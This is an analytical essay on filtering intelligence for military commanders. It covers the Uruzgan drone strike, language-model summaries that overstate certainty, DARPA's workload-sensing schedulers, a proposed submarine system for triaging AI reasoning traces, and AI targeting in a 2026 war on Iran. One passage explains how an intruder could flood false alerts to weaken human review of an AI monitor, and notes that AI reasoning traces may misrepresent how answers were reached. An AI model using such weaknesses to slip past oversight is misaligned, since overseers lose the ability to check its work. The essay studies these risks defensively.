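On 21 February 2010, US helicopters destroyed three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, killing up to 23 civilians and injuring 12. People filtered all the information for the commander, without AI. The military recorded much of what they said, so we can trace how a fact weakened as they passed it along.

A US Special Forces team was searching the village of Khod with Afghan troops. Intercepted radio calls suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack, but the only link between the calls and the convoy was that the vehicles were in the area. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) lists the Americans who tracked the convoy for more than four hours, including a Predator drone crew in Nevada and video analysts in Florida. The ground commander couldn't see the vehicles and relied on what the drone crew told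 his air controller by radio. The analysts, known as screeners, had no direct link to the controller and sent typed messages to the drone crew.

The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructed these exchanges from the investigation's files in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. At 5:36 a.m. the screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle, and two minutes later reported two. The crew didn't believe it. The pilot complained that the screeners hadn't said "possible child", then told the controller there were "two possible children". An intelligence sergeant later read the screeners' messages into the record. The word "possible" doesn't appear in that reading, although the sergeant maintained that all such reports were only "possible" before the strike.

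*Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) quotes the next change from the transcript. At 7:38 the pilot passed on a count of 21 military-age males and two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator, who ran the drone's camera, guessed about twelve, the pilot called them adolescents, and the screeners agreed. By 7:40 the controller was saying that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, although, as Holder points out, the scene had not changed.

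At about 7:10, when the vehicles had turned away from Khod, the screeners sent another message, which the pilot didn't pass on at all. It said the vehicles were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking" ("blue" means friendly). The crew thought the convoy might still be circling round to attack. The ground commander became convinced that the vehicles were about to complete an encirclement, and the helicopters struck at about 8:46. Nobody found any weapons afterwards.

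According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the official investigation led by Maj. Gen. Timothy McHale found that drone personnel "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force, and that command posts failed to analyse the situation properly. The ground commander had waited for hours before acting. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes McHale as saying that inaccurate reporting "wasted" that time.

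McHale also found that the crew had led the commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents. But the transcript shows that the controller heard about possible children and then about adolescents, so less was lost than this finding suggests. An inspector who checked only whether anyone had mentioned children would have found nothing wrong.

### What people miss in an unfiltered feed

Shanker and Richtel (2011) reported in *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* that Air Force and Army officials saw information overload as an underlying cause of the deaths. The drone crew had to watch the video while taking part in dozens of typed and radio exchanges. An officer briefed on the inquiry said the deaths would have been avoided "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately".

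The crew noticed the reports of children immediately and argued about them, but discounted them because they had already decided that the convoy was hostile. Overload may have made the crew's judgement worse, but it doesn't explain why they discounted the reports.

Other people at Uruzgan provide better evidence for filtering. Col. Gus Benton, who commanded special operations forces from Bagram, saw the drone's live video and pressed for a strike, believing the vehicles were closing in on Khod. They were about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the Americans first saw them and about 15 kilometres away when the helicopters attacked. An icon in the corner of the picture showed their direction of travel, but Benton told investigators he had missed it. A line of text giving their distance from Khod and whether it was increasing would have helped him more than the video.

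A headquarters cannot have its staff watch everything either. Shanker and Richtel described a 25-year-old lieutenant at Langley Air Force Base who monitored ten screens for 12 hours a day while following up to 30 typed conversations and listening to a pilot. Someone in that position filters by looking away from nine screens to watch the tenth, and leaves no record of what they missed.

The imagined Ukrainian captain in Matei and Reed's case for filtering avoids this problem, but he relies on a description of video he hasn't watched in full, as the ground commander at Uruzgan did. If an analyst at headquarters noticed a child in the video, the captain would need to hear about it before the weapon landed.

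### Comparing a filter's losses with a reader's

Filtering can reduce the number of important items a reader misses, even if the filter removes some of them. Suppose that 1,000 items arrive and ten of them matter. An overloaded reader who receives all 1,000 notices 40% of the important items and misses six. If a filter cuts the pile but keeps nine of the ten, the reader has more time for each item and notices 85% of those nine. The reader then overlooks 1.35 important items on average, and the filter has removed one, so the total loss is about 2.4.

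| Arrangement | Removed by filter | Overlooked by reader | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, overloaded reader (notices 40%) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Filter keeps 9 of 10, reader notices 85% | 1 | 1.35 | 2.35 |
| Filter keeps 4 of 10, reader notices 85% | 6 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| No filter, reader with enough time (notices 80%) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The numbers are invented, but the rule behind them is general. A filter reduces the number of missed items when

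*share the filter keeps × share the reader then notices > share the reader would notice unaided*

If a reader notices 85% of the important items a filter shows but only 40% when reading everything unaided, the filter has to keep only 47% of the important items for the reader to notice as many as without it. Even a mediocre filter can therefore help an overloaded reader. But if the reader has enough time to notice 80% unaided, the filter must keep 94%, so a command might switch its filter off on a quiet night.

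The filter also looks worse when several people read the same material. A second reader may notice an item the first overlooked, but no reader can find one the filter removed. If five people read the full 1,000 items and make independent mistakes, each noticing 40%, together they miss on average only 0.8 of the ten. Five people behind the filter still miss at least one. Few headquarters could spare five readers, and their mistakes would probably overlap, but the comparison shows why a filter's errors need separate attention.

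Counting items also treats them as equally important. Suppose the filter always removes the same one of the ten, perhaps because it was designed to find threats and that item reports the presence of children. On the figures above, filtering does more harm than good once that item matters about ten times as much as each of the others. A report that would stop a strike on a family could easily matter that much.

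### What language models omit and overstate

Newer command systems rewrite reports as well as selecting them. JAPCC, a NATO air power centre, says the alliance's version of Maven uses language models and other machine learning to combine separate data sources. A model that condenses 40 reports into a paragraph also filters them, and its mistakes are hard to spot because a distorted sentence reads as smoothly as an accurate one.

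Uncertainty is particularly easy to lose. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested three language models on 1,200 clinical documents, in which annotators had rated the certainty of 9,184 statements on a five-level scale. When the models summarised or revised the documents with an ordinary prompt, they preserved the original level of certainty less than half the time. They turned roughly two in five of the statements they retained into definite claims, the equivalent of changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia". A more guarded prompt helped only slightly.

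Medical notes, like intelligence reports, use words such as "probable" and "possible" to show how certain the writer is. The models mostly erred by overstating certainty, whereas the drone crew had made the presence of a child seem less certain. A model that made the same error with intelligence reports would describe a possible missile launcher as a launcher, which could be just as dangerous.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier work in which models reported confidence averaging 94% however good or bad their explanations were. A self-reported figure like that can't replace the original analyst's "moderate confidence".

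Summaries can also lose precision and dissent. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) found that model summaries often kept the intended meaning, but in one example "more than 200 people" became "a large crowd". A planner estimating civilian harm would need the number. When sources conflict, models may drift towards a "spurious consensus", according to research cited in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026). Disagreement was important at Uruzgan, where a commander who read that the convoy was "possibly flanking" would not have learned that the screeners had rejected the idea.

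The age of information is lost in much the same way. If one report placed a launcher beside a bridge at 09:10 and another placed civilians there at 09:50, a summary in the present tense may imply that both are there at once, even though the launcher left at 09:20. Press accounts of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, also mention outdated intelligence.

Few tests use military material. *MA-Bench* (2026) has language models write operational planning briefs and scores them against detailed checklists. Of the twelve planning steps, the models scored lowest on the commander's critical information requirements, the list that defines what a filter should let through. In one brief, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 omitted partners, host nations and the UN refugee agency from its known facts, although it cited the relevant paragraph three times. The checklists also penalise a brief that treats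 an Iranian proxy's responsibility as confirmed when the intelligence summary gives it only moderate confidence.

Individual failures like these don't show how often a model would mislead a commander. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) surveyed a neighbouring field and found no paper in which a language-model system fully met the standard for verified intelligence. That standard requires a traceable source for every claim, well-calibrated confidence, disclosure of disagreements between sources, and review by an analyst. Some models could draft structured reports in the early stages of an investigation, but for complex attacks, none produced reports that analysts would accept.

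### Safeguards and the attention they take

The simplest precaution is to let certain facts bypass the filter in their original words. A command could require any report of children, or any withdrawn identification, to reach the person who authorises the strike. This would take a few seconds per report, plus time spent on false alarms. The wording of reports also matters. After Uruzgan, US Forces-Afghanistan called for standard terminology, and the Army warned in guidance that "flanking" can suggest hostile intent where there is none. McHale recommended dropping "military-age male", which had come to imply hostility.

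When a language model summarizes reports, the software can copy each report's source, confidence level and time into separate fields so that the model cannot rewrite them. This makes the summary longer, but a reader can take in "moderate confidence, 09:10" at a glance.

Linking each claim to its source lets a reviewer check the wording. If a summary makes 20 claims and each takes 15 seconds to check, a full review takes five minutes, and checking only the four claims that a strike depends on takes one minute. But links can't show what the summary left out, and, as Claude Opus 5's brief showed, a summary can cite a source without conveying its content.

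Showing the commander a count of withheld items takes less effort but is easier to ignore. A commander who saw "900 items withheld" every day would soon stop paying attention to it. "900 withheld, two mentioning children" gives the commander a reason to ask a question, but only if the software has recognised what those two reports are about.

Someone also has to read a random sample of the withheld items, and it should not be the overloaded officer the filter is meant to help. If the filter withholds 900 items and one of them matters, a 5% sample contains 45 items and takes 15 minutes to read at 20 seconds each. The sample has only a one-in-20 chance of including the important item, so it will rarely help with that day's decision. Over 20 such days, though, sampling should find about one important item, which gives the command a rough idea of how many the filter withholds.

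An independent second channel offers more protection for an individual decision. If two filters each keep nine of ten important items and make unrelated mistakes, both will drop the same item only about once in a hundred. To keep their mistakes unrelated, the filters need different rules and preferably different sources, which would also make it harder for an enemy to influence what gets through. The second channel needs its own staff, and the commander has to spend time on disagreements between the two channels.

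It also needs its own route to the commander. Shortly after 8:00 on the morning of the Uruzgan strike, a military lawyer at Kandahar watched the drone video and saw no sign of hostile intent. He was also concerned that children were probably present. Officers there agreed to send helicopters to stop the vehicles so that troops could search them, but the ground commander didn't know this. His satellite phone was probably switched off to save its batteries. To ask him to turn it on, the officers would have had to type a message to the drone crew in Nevada and rely on the pilot to radio it to him.

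## Can a system tell when its user is overloaded?

A limit that suits a reviewer in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon. The earlier cap of 21 targets an hour keeps a reviewer busy 70% of the time if each target takes two minutes. If answering radio calls during an attack slows the reviewer to four minutes per target, the cap allows 84 minutes of work every hour. On a quiet night, when each target takes one minute, the reviewer is idle for most of the hour.

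People also differ in how many messages they can handle. In one experiment, the engineering company Honeywell sent six volunteers radio messages at an increasing rate until each person's performance began to drop. Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2005) report in *A Joint Human-Automation Cognitive System to Support Rapid Decision-Making in Hostile Environments* that the resulting rates ranged from two to 12 messages a minute. A fixed rate would overload one of those people or waste most of another's capacity. A system that could sense overload might set a suitable rate for each person and adjust it during the day.

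### What a system can measure

The simplest method is to ask the user. Researchers often use NASA's Task Load Index, on which people rate the mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration of a task. But people usually fill it in after the work, and answering during the work adds another task. Users also can't report being too busy to deal with a problem they haven't noticed.

Task performance is easy to measure because the software already records how fast a reviewer answers and how many items are waiting. But mistakes appear only after overload has begun, and slow answers are ambiguous, since a reviewer who spends three minutes on a house may be struggling or doing the job properly.

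Sensors on the body might give an earlier warning. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and other devices measure heartbeat, pupil size or the skin's electrical conductance. These signals respond to mental work, but also to running, fear or a change in the light.

The last source of information about workload is the user's surroundings, such as the number of aircraft on a radar screen. The user doesn't have to wear a sensor, but the estimate is the same for a veteran and a beginner.

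### The Navy's test of 20 gauges

In the early 2000s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a programme called Augmented Cognition, which aimed to make computers adapt to their users' mental state. The first step was to find out whether sensors could detect that state during realistic work. *DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment (TIE)* (St. John, Kobus and Morrison, 2003) describes how 11 research groups brought 20 "cognitive state gauges" to San Diego in March 2003.

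Eight people played a game in which they protected a convoy from aircraft. Between 6 and 24 aircraft appeared every 75 seconds, and the player had to identify them, warn off the threatening ones and shoot down any that ignored the warning. The researchers also varied the share of ambiguous aircraft and sometimes added a listening task.

Eleven gauges responded to at least one of these three changes, and five more showed weaker signs of a response. Testing 20 gauges against three changes makes 60 comparisons, which would produce about three positive results by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. But most gauges worked for some people and not for others. Two of the few consistent gauges used only a computer mouse, recording how often people clicked and how hard they pressed. One session ended early because the equipment hurt the participant.

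The experiment tested whether the gauges followed the difficulty of the game, which was already available from the game software. A body sensor has to provide information beyond that, for example by showing that 18 aircraft are too many today for an officer who coped with 18 yesterday. The 2003 results don't show that any gauge could do this.

### How the Communications Scheduler worked

Honeywell's part of the programme concerned foot soldiers, whom the US Army planned to connect by a digital network. Its researchers heard about a raid in which a commander missed a radio message that the plan had changed, and learned of the change only when another commander grabbed him. He then radioed his own troops, who didn't respond either.

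The Communications Scheduler was meant to get important messages through and keep less important ones from distracting the user. In *The Communications Scheduler*, Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues (2005) set out the rules of the system's second version, which worked as a loop.

1. Sensors record the soldier's brain activity, heartbeat, pupil size, skin conductance and muscle tension.
2. Software turns the recordings into five gauges. Three of them estimate workload. One of these, the engagement index, divides the strength of faster brain waves (beta) by that of slower ones (alpha and theta).
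3. If any of the three workload gauges reads high, the system treats workload as high.
4. The scheduler then chooses how to present each message. Under high workload, the soldier hears urgent messages after a louder warning tone, while all others appear as text on a tablet computer.
5. After a spoken message, the other two gauges estimate whether the soldier had enough attention to spare to understand it. Unless both indicate that the soldier did, the scheduler repeats the message once if it is critical to the mission, with a still louder tone if it is also urgent. It doesn't repeat low-priority messages.
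6. The scheduler keeps sending less urgent messages to the tablet until the soldier has caught up and pressed a "messages read" button, even if workload has fallen in the meantime.

The third step allows for differences between people, since one person's overload may show in the heartbeat and another's in the brain waves. But it also causes more false alarms. If each gauge wrongly reads high 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one of the three will do so 27% of the time.

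The sixth step prevents confusion. If the scheduler switched back to speech whenever workload dipped, a soldier might hear the third message in an exchange while the first two sat unread on the tablet. A soldier who heard nothing might also wonder whether the scheduler was holding messages back or something had gone wrong with the mission.

### The first test, in 2004

Twelve men aged 18 to 30 tested the first version in a video game, where each led a platoon through a hostile city while shooting enemies and answering the radio. *Closing the Loop of an Adaptive System with Cognitive State* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2004) reports that the scheduler repeated 71.6% of the messages that participants had failed to answer properly and 23.7% of those they had already acknowledged.

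The second figure sounds much better than the first, but participants acknowledged most messages (72.5%) the first time. Out of 100 messages, the scheduler would repeat about 20 that the participant had missed and 17 they had acknowledged. Nearly half the repeats may have been unnecessary, though some repeats of acknowledged messages were probably needed, because a busy person can say "acknowledge" without taking anything in.

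Participants remembered more of the messages' content when workload was high, and they hit more enemies. They didn't answer significantly more messages, and they took longer to reach their objective, partly because some stopped to listen whenever they heard a warning tone.

### "At least 100%" better

The scheduler became known for the results of its second version, which 14 people tested in a similar game. Without the scheduler, they responded correctly to 57 of 143 messages. With it, they responded correctly to 114, twice as many. They also answered 49 of 84 questions about the situation correctly, up from 22. Dorneich and colleagues report that gain as 125%, but their counts give 123%. Participants shot as well with the scheduler as without it and didn't report a higher workload.

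These gains are large, but they look larger when expressed as percentages of a low starting figure. Correct responses rose from 40% to 80% of messages, and correct answers from 26% to 58%, so people using the scheduler still got about four in ten questions wrong. The game also alternated between extremely busy and extremely quiet periods. The researchers chose this design after the first test showed the greatest benefit at very high workload, so an officer with a moderate workload should expect a smaller benefit.

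It is also unclear how much of the gain came from sensing workload. The scheduler repeated messages, sounded louder tones, displayed reminders and turned speech into text, and the same participants had none of this help when they played without the scheduler. Text alone lets people read messages later that they would have missed in speech. A much simpler device that always sent routine messages as text and repeated urgent ones might have achieved a good part of the improvement without sensors.

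Another Honeywell experiment provides better evidence for sensing. Twelve people guarded a simulated building while keeping several running counts in their heads. Dorneich and colleagues tested a scheduler that held messages back when the gauges indicated that participants were memorising, and compared it with one that timed messages at random. Participants did more than 150% better on the memory task with the gauges. That suggests the timing mattered, although random timing is a weak baseline. The researchers could also have timed the messages by the task, since they knew when participants had counts to remember.

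### Outdoors, in 2006

By 2006 Honeywell had moved the test into a field behind its laboratory in Minneapolis. Eight men walked a marked route while keeping count of the people reported to them by radio, directing three squads and solving a maths problem twice a minute. In *Neuro-Physiologically-Driven Adaptive Automation to Improve Decision Making Under Stress*, Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2006) classified each man's workload as high or low from brain signals alone. They first recorded five to ten minutes of his brain activity at both levels to train the software for him individually. The software was then right more than 70% of the time for every participant, and up to 95% for the best.

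| During busy periods | Without scheduler | With scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Radio counts correct | 67.4% | 95.7% |
| Squad monitoring correct | 68.2% | 95.8% |
| Time to respond to a maths problem | 8.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Questions about low-priority messages correct | 30% | 0% |

The faster response to the maths problems was not quite statistically significant, and the scheduler made no significant difference to the two main tasks in quiet periods. The zero in the last row is unsurprising, because the men were questioned before they had time to read the deferred messages. The researchers called this a temporary loss that might be worth accepting, which is fair if the messages are unimportant. But a soldier who has to act before reading them will not know what they contained.

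The men also had to ignore counts meant for two other platoon leaders. If the low-priority counts that the scheduler moved to text included these, the scheduler helped mainly by removing a distraction. An ordinary filter could do the same by checking who each message was for.

### Four successes and one figure of 98%

Honeywell was one of four teams in this phase of the programme. *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress* (Morrison, Kobus and Brown, 2006), the Navy's report on all four teams, called the phase "an unqualified success".

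| Team and user | DARPA's goal | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Honeywell, foot soldier | 100% | 100% with the scheduler |
| DaimlerChrysler, armoured vehicle driver | 100% | 108% for hearing, 72% for vision |
| Lockheed Martin, Tomahawk missile coordinator | 500% | 642% |
| Boeing, drone operator | 100% | 241% |

DARPA had set the goals beforehand, and the 100% Honeywell claimed was the minimum it needed to pass. DaimlerChrysler tested five people on public roads, and the report counts its goals as met although the result for vision fell short. Lockheed Martin tested 15 volunteers. A 642% improvement would be impressive if it raised the success rate from 10% to about 74%, but a rise from 1% to about 7% would still mean failing most of the time.

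The report also gives an accuracy of 98% for Honeywell's gauges, far above what the outdoor test found. The researchers had written demanding events into the game and checked afterwards whether the gauges read high during them. This check didn't cover overload at other times, and a gauge that always read high would have scored perfectly. The outdoor range of 70% to 95% is therefore a better guide to what a headquarters could expect.

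DaimlerChrysler and Boeing both combined measurements of the body with information about the situation. DaimlerChrysler added readings from the vehicle to identify demanding traffic, and one version of Boeing's system intervened only when the sensors showed a high load and either a backlog was growing or an urgent target had appeared. Requiring two signs should reduce false alarms, but it would also miss some cases where only one is present.

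### What became of the programme

The Army tested the technology in field exercises. In July 2007, Honeywell fitted sensors under one squad leader's helmet during a mock battle at Fort Dix, New Jersey. *Augmented Cognition Transition* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2009) gives the accuracy as more than 80%. That figure is the chance that the software would rate a random busy moment as busier than a random quiet one, not the share of moments it classified correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

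The result also comes from about 31 minutes of a six-hour mission. Reviewers used the video to choose two clearly busy and two clearly quiet periods in which the squad leader moved little and the signal was good. The heart monitor's battery had died by then. In March 2008, two Special Forces team leaders wore gel-free sensors, and the average score on the same measure was 75%. It rose to 87% when the software smoothed its readings over ten seconds. Smoothing over a full minute improved the score further, but the delay may mean that the system doesn't detect an overload until after the missile has landed.

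In both exercises, the software learned from part of a mission and classified the rest of it. Dorneich and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked the data to build models that would work well at other times and under other conditions. A headquarters would need such models unless every officer recalibrated the system at the start of each shift.

By then, the Army's interest had also shifted from letting software reschedule messages to showing a soldier's workload to their commander, who would decide what to do about it. The 2009 report ended by recommending longer studies of stress, fatigue and lack of sleep.

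Sensors have improved since then. Conklin and colleagues cite 2024 laboratory work in which a combination of body measurements identified workload with more than 90% accuracy. But in 2026 they considered such equipment too invasive or fragile for a submarine crew and proposed doing without it.

### Reading the submarine instead of the sailor

Their design is for the sailor described earlier, who runs a submarine's combat control system and also watches for computer intrusions. An AI system examines suspicious activity on the network and writes a step-by-step justification, or reasoning trace, for each verdict. The sailor can't read every trace, so the design uses data the submarine already records to estimate how busy the control room is.

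| Recorded data | Estimated load |
|---|---|
| Torpedo in the water, weapon powered or man overboard | High |
| Periscope depth, or travelling on the surface | High |
| Running deep | Low |
| More than 15 nearby vessels or other contacts | High |
| Three or more manoeuvres in the past hour | High |
| Training displays in use | Low |

The software also rates the risk of each trace and estimates how long it would take to review. For the second estimate, Conklin and colleagues rely on a 2025 study of content moderation, in which longer AI reasoning went with longer human decisions. The system then picks one of four actions for each trace:

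- handle it automatically and keep a record;
- have the sailor check only its riskiest step;
- have the sailor check the whole trace;
- send it to specialists on shore, if the submarine can communicate.

Suppose 20 traces are waiting, a full check takes five minutes and checking one step takes one minute. With 20 minutes, the sailor could fully check the two riskiest traces and check one step in each of ten more. With two minutes, the sailor could check one step in each of the two riskiest, and the software would handle the other 18. A single step is weak evidence, especially because AI reasoning traces often don't reflect how the model reached its answer.

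Conklin and colleagues keep load separate from *exposure*, the likelihood that a real attack could get in through outside connections. During a routine communications period, the crew has time and the network is open, so the sailor should see more alerts. When the submarine is dodging a torpedo with no outside connection, the crew is busy and an intrusion is less likely, so minor alerts can wait. A single score combining load and exposure might be "medium" in both cases, hiding the difference between them. When load and exposure are both high, the choice depends on how serious the alert is and whether help is available from shore.

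Depth complicates that last option. By these rules, a sailor has time to spare when the submarine is deep, but can't contact the shore from there. Outside help may be available near the surface, but the sailor may then be too busy to brief anyone.

No one has tested any of this. Conklin and colleagues' central claim is that the submarine's surroundings predict how well people review, but they call this a hypothesis that could turn out false. The thresholds in the table are also proposals. Researchers could test them in a simulator by giving sailors traces with known errors at different depths and contact counts. They would then have to show that the surroundings predict missed errors better than the AI's own confidence does. The estimate also covers the whole room, so it would miss the sixfold difference between individuals that Honeywell found.

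### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose an officer is overloaded for ten minutes in every 100, and a sensor is right 80% of the time whether the officer is overloaded or not. The sensor will flag eight of the ten overloaded minutes, but also 18 of the other 90. If the system holds messages back whenever the sensor flags overload, the officer could have dealt with them in 18 of those 26 minutes, more than two-thirds of the time.

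These errors may also come when an officer most needs information. A racing heart can mean that the officer has too much to do, or has just recognised a threat and urgently wants to know more about it. A system that classifies both as overload would cut the flow of reports in either case.

Any adaptive system should have Honeywell's rule that urgent messages always get through, but the rule depends on someone labelling the messages correctly. At Uruzgan, a report that the vehicles were too far away to threaten the troops might well have been labelled routine.

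An enemy could exploit the estimate as well. Under the submarine rules, a cluster of fishing boats could push the number of contacts above 15 and raise the threshold for minor alerts just as an intrusion began. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals because an attacker might influence them, but they still list alert volume as an input to their capacity estimate. If it remains an input, an intruder could set off hundreds of false alerts to make the system show fewer real ones. Their separate measure of exposure offers some protection, but only if the intruder is using a connection known to be open.

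### Relief that breeds complacency

A sailor who sees the software handle 18 traces out of 20 during every busy watch may start to approve the remaining two without thinking. Conklin and colleagues accept that their design creates this risk. They also accept that people are most prone to it when they have several jobs at once, which is when the software takes over most of the work.

They therefore treat two features as essential. An audit log keeps every trace that the software handled alone, so that a reviewer can later see what it hid and why. The system also makes the sailor periodically review a trace it would otherwise have handled itself. These reviews are mainly meant to keep the sailor in practice and alert to the software's mistakes, whereas the samples of withheld items discussed earlier measure how good a filter is.

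The system should not force a sailor to review a minor warning while a torpedo is approaching. If it saves the samples for quiet periods, it should draw some of them from traces it hid during busy periods, because the sailor had the least chance to question those decisions.

### Consent and command

Volunteers in Honeywell's experiments could leave, but a soldier under orders is less able to refuse a sensor. At Fort Dix, the squad leader's superiors could see his workload as a symbol on their map display. There is a reasonable case for this, since leaders have always judged who is fit for the next task by looking at them, and they can't do that when a platoon is spread across a town. But unlike a glance, a log of an officer's brain activity is a record that a promotion board or an inquiry into a bad strike could later use. Officers who expected that would have good reason to distrust the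 equipment or wear it loosely.

Estimating workload from the surroundings avoids most of this problem, because the submarine's depth and manoeuvres don't measure an individual sailor's stress. If a force uses body sensors, it could show each reading to the wearer first, delete it at the end of the shift and bar its use in discipline or promotion.

The problem is harder when the overloaded person is the commander. A staff officer who decides that the general has heard enough for now is responsible for that decision, and the general can overrule it. A system that holds reports back because of a pulse reading should be at least as easy to overrule. It should display a notice when it starts holding reports back and have a single control to stop it. Some commanders will use that control when they are overloaded, but if the sensors are wrong as often as those tested outdoors, the commander should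 still make the final decision.

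## Do faster decisions bring military advantage?

Caps, compulsory waits, paced queues and systems that hold reports back from an overloaded officer all slow a force down. Commanders will accept these measures only if the lost time does little harm in battle, and advocates of faster decisions have good reasons to think it does a lot of harm.

### The case for speed

A force that acts quickly can strike before its enemy adapts. Suppose an enemy battalion needs an hour to move once a drone has found it. An attacker who takes 90 minutes to strike will hit an empty field, but one who takes 45 will hit the battalion, and the survivors will have to reorganise while the next strike is on its way. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said that AI meant leaders could "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (quoted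 in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

In this example, the whole gain comes from getting below an hour. Cutting the time from 45 minutes to 40 would change very little.

Other targets move whether or not anyone has found them. Suppose a mobile missile launcher stays in one place for 30 minutes on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that it is still there after *t* minutes is then e^(−t/30). If a force needs 12 minutes to find and hit a launcher without any review, adding review has these effects:

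| Review time | Total time | Chance the launcher is still there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 minutes | 67% |
| 5 seconds | 12 minutes 5 seconds | 67% |
| 2 minutes | 14 minutes | 63% |
| 10 minutes | 22 minutes | 48% |

A ten-minute review would let about 19 more launchers out of 100 escape, and some of those would later fire. The same delay would not let any targets escape if they were bridges, because bridges can't move. Against a mass missile attack, even a few seconds per target can be too long, so navies set automatic rules in advance.

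Some gains in speed don't shorten anyone's review. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), Lt. Col. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, reports that the head of Air Force special operations credited AI with getting threat intelligence to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 to 30 minutes. A jet flying at 800 kilometres per hour covers more than 300 kilometres in 25 minutes, so the old warnings could arrive after it had passed the danger.

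### When deciding takes a tenth of the time

A faster decision shortens an operation only by the time people used to spend deciding. If deciding takes up a share *d* of the whole cycle, and software makes it *s* times faster, then

*new cycle time = old cycle time × (1 − d + d ÷ s)*

Suppose a cycle takes 100 minutes, ten of which are spent deciding. Halving the decision time shortens the cycle to 95 minutes. Even an instantaneous decision would shorten it only to 90, so speeding up the decision alone can shorten the cycle by at most 10%. With a 90-minute cycle, a force working around the clock would complete 16 cycles a day instead of 14.4.

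The same arithmetic supports allowing more time for review. In a 100-minute cycle, doubling the decision time from 10 minutes to 20 lengthens the cycle by only 10%. This argument weakens as machines speed up the other steps. If those steps shrink from 90 minutes to 9, doubling the decision time lengthens the cycle from 19 minutes to 29, or by 53%.

A longer decision cycle doesn't necessarily reduce the number of strikes. If a command has enough reviewers working in parallel, a two-minute review delays each strike by two minutes but leaves the number of strikes per day unchanged. The command does need more staff, and some targets escape during the delay.

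### Where the time goes in an air campaign

In large operations, most of the delay comes from planning and coordination. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco break down the 72-hour cycle that US forces use to plan air strikes.

| Stage | Hours before the day's missions begin |
|---|---|
| Setting objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 |
| Developing and ranking targets | 60 to 36 |
| Choosing weapons and allocating aircraft | 48 to 18 |
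| Writing and sending orders | 18 to 12 |
| Interval between orders and missions | 12 to 0 |

They expect AI to speed up the three middle stages, whose durations add up to 60 hours. Because two of those stages overlap, the three take only 48 hours from start to finish. Even if software completed all three instantly, the cycle would still take 24 hours if nothing else changed.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco predict smaller gains. Allocating aircraft might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18, and producing orders might take only as long as people need to review them. If allocation took three hours, producing orders took one, and nothing else changed, the cycle would fall from 72 hours to between 52 and 58.

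A general's quick decision does little to speed up air strikes that are planned in advance. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two researchers saw Gen. Tommy Franks repeatedly frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen targets that had newly become priorities. Planners normally fix the target list 36 hours before the missions begin. Adding a target after that means taking aircraft off another mission, which can disrupt refuelling and escorts throughout the plan. A few aircraft stay on call for urgent targets, but not enough to hit dozens at once. Software that worked out the resulting changes to the plan would have helped Franks more than software that made the original decision for him.

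In ammunition resupply, speeding up one step leaves the delays in the others. Planners forecast what the guns will need, find out what each unit has left, order the ammunition, and plan its delivery. Maven already holds the target information for the forecast, but the units' stock reports are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate, and staff still draw up the orders by hand. Suppose planning a delivery takes six hours and the drive takes four. Software that plans it in ten minutes would cut the total from ten hours to just over four, nearly all of it driving. Any further improvement would have to come from closer depots, more lorries or better roads.

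Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the main obstacle to such software is access to data, much of which individual units keep in their own spreadsheets and slides. They add that planners could use the hours they save on resupply to respond faster or to examine the plan more carefully. A headquarters could therefore speed up the whole operation while lengthening human review. But leaders who have seen software process information in seconds may underestimate how long people need to exercise judgement, and shorten the review too.

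### The 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about 320 a day afterwards.

The 86-second figure doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many people can review targets at the same time, and an attacker who chooses when to start a war can examine fixed targets for months beforehand. The first day's total may have depended more on how many aircraft and missiles were ready than on how fast commanders decided.

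Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to attack it, he said in a speech described in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Brennan writes that Anthropic's Claude added a layer of reasoning within Maven. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government said it had used Elon Musk's company's AI to enable strikes when it defended his data centre in a lawsuit.

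On 11 March Cooper wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, but that AI could cut processes from hours or even days to seconds. Cooper didn't say how long those final decisions took or how many each person made. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window for review, but gave no figure either.

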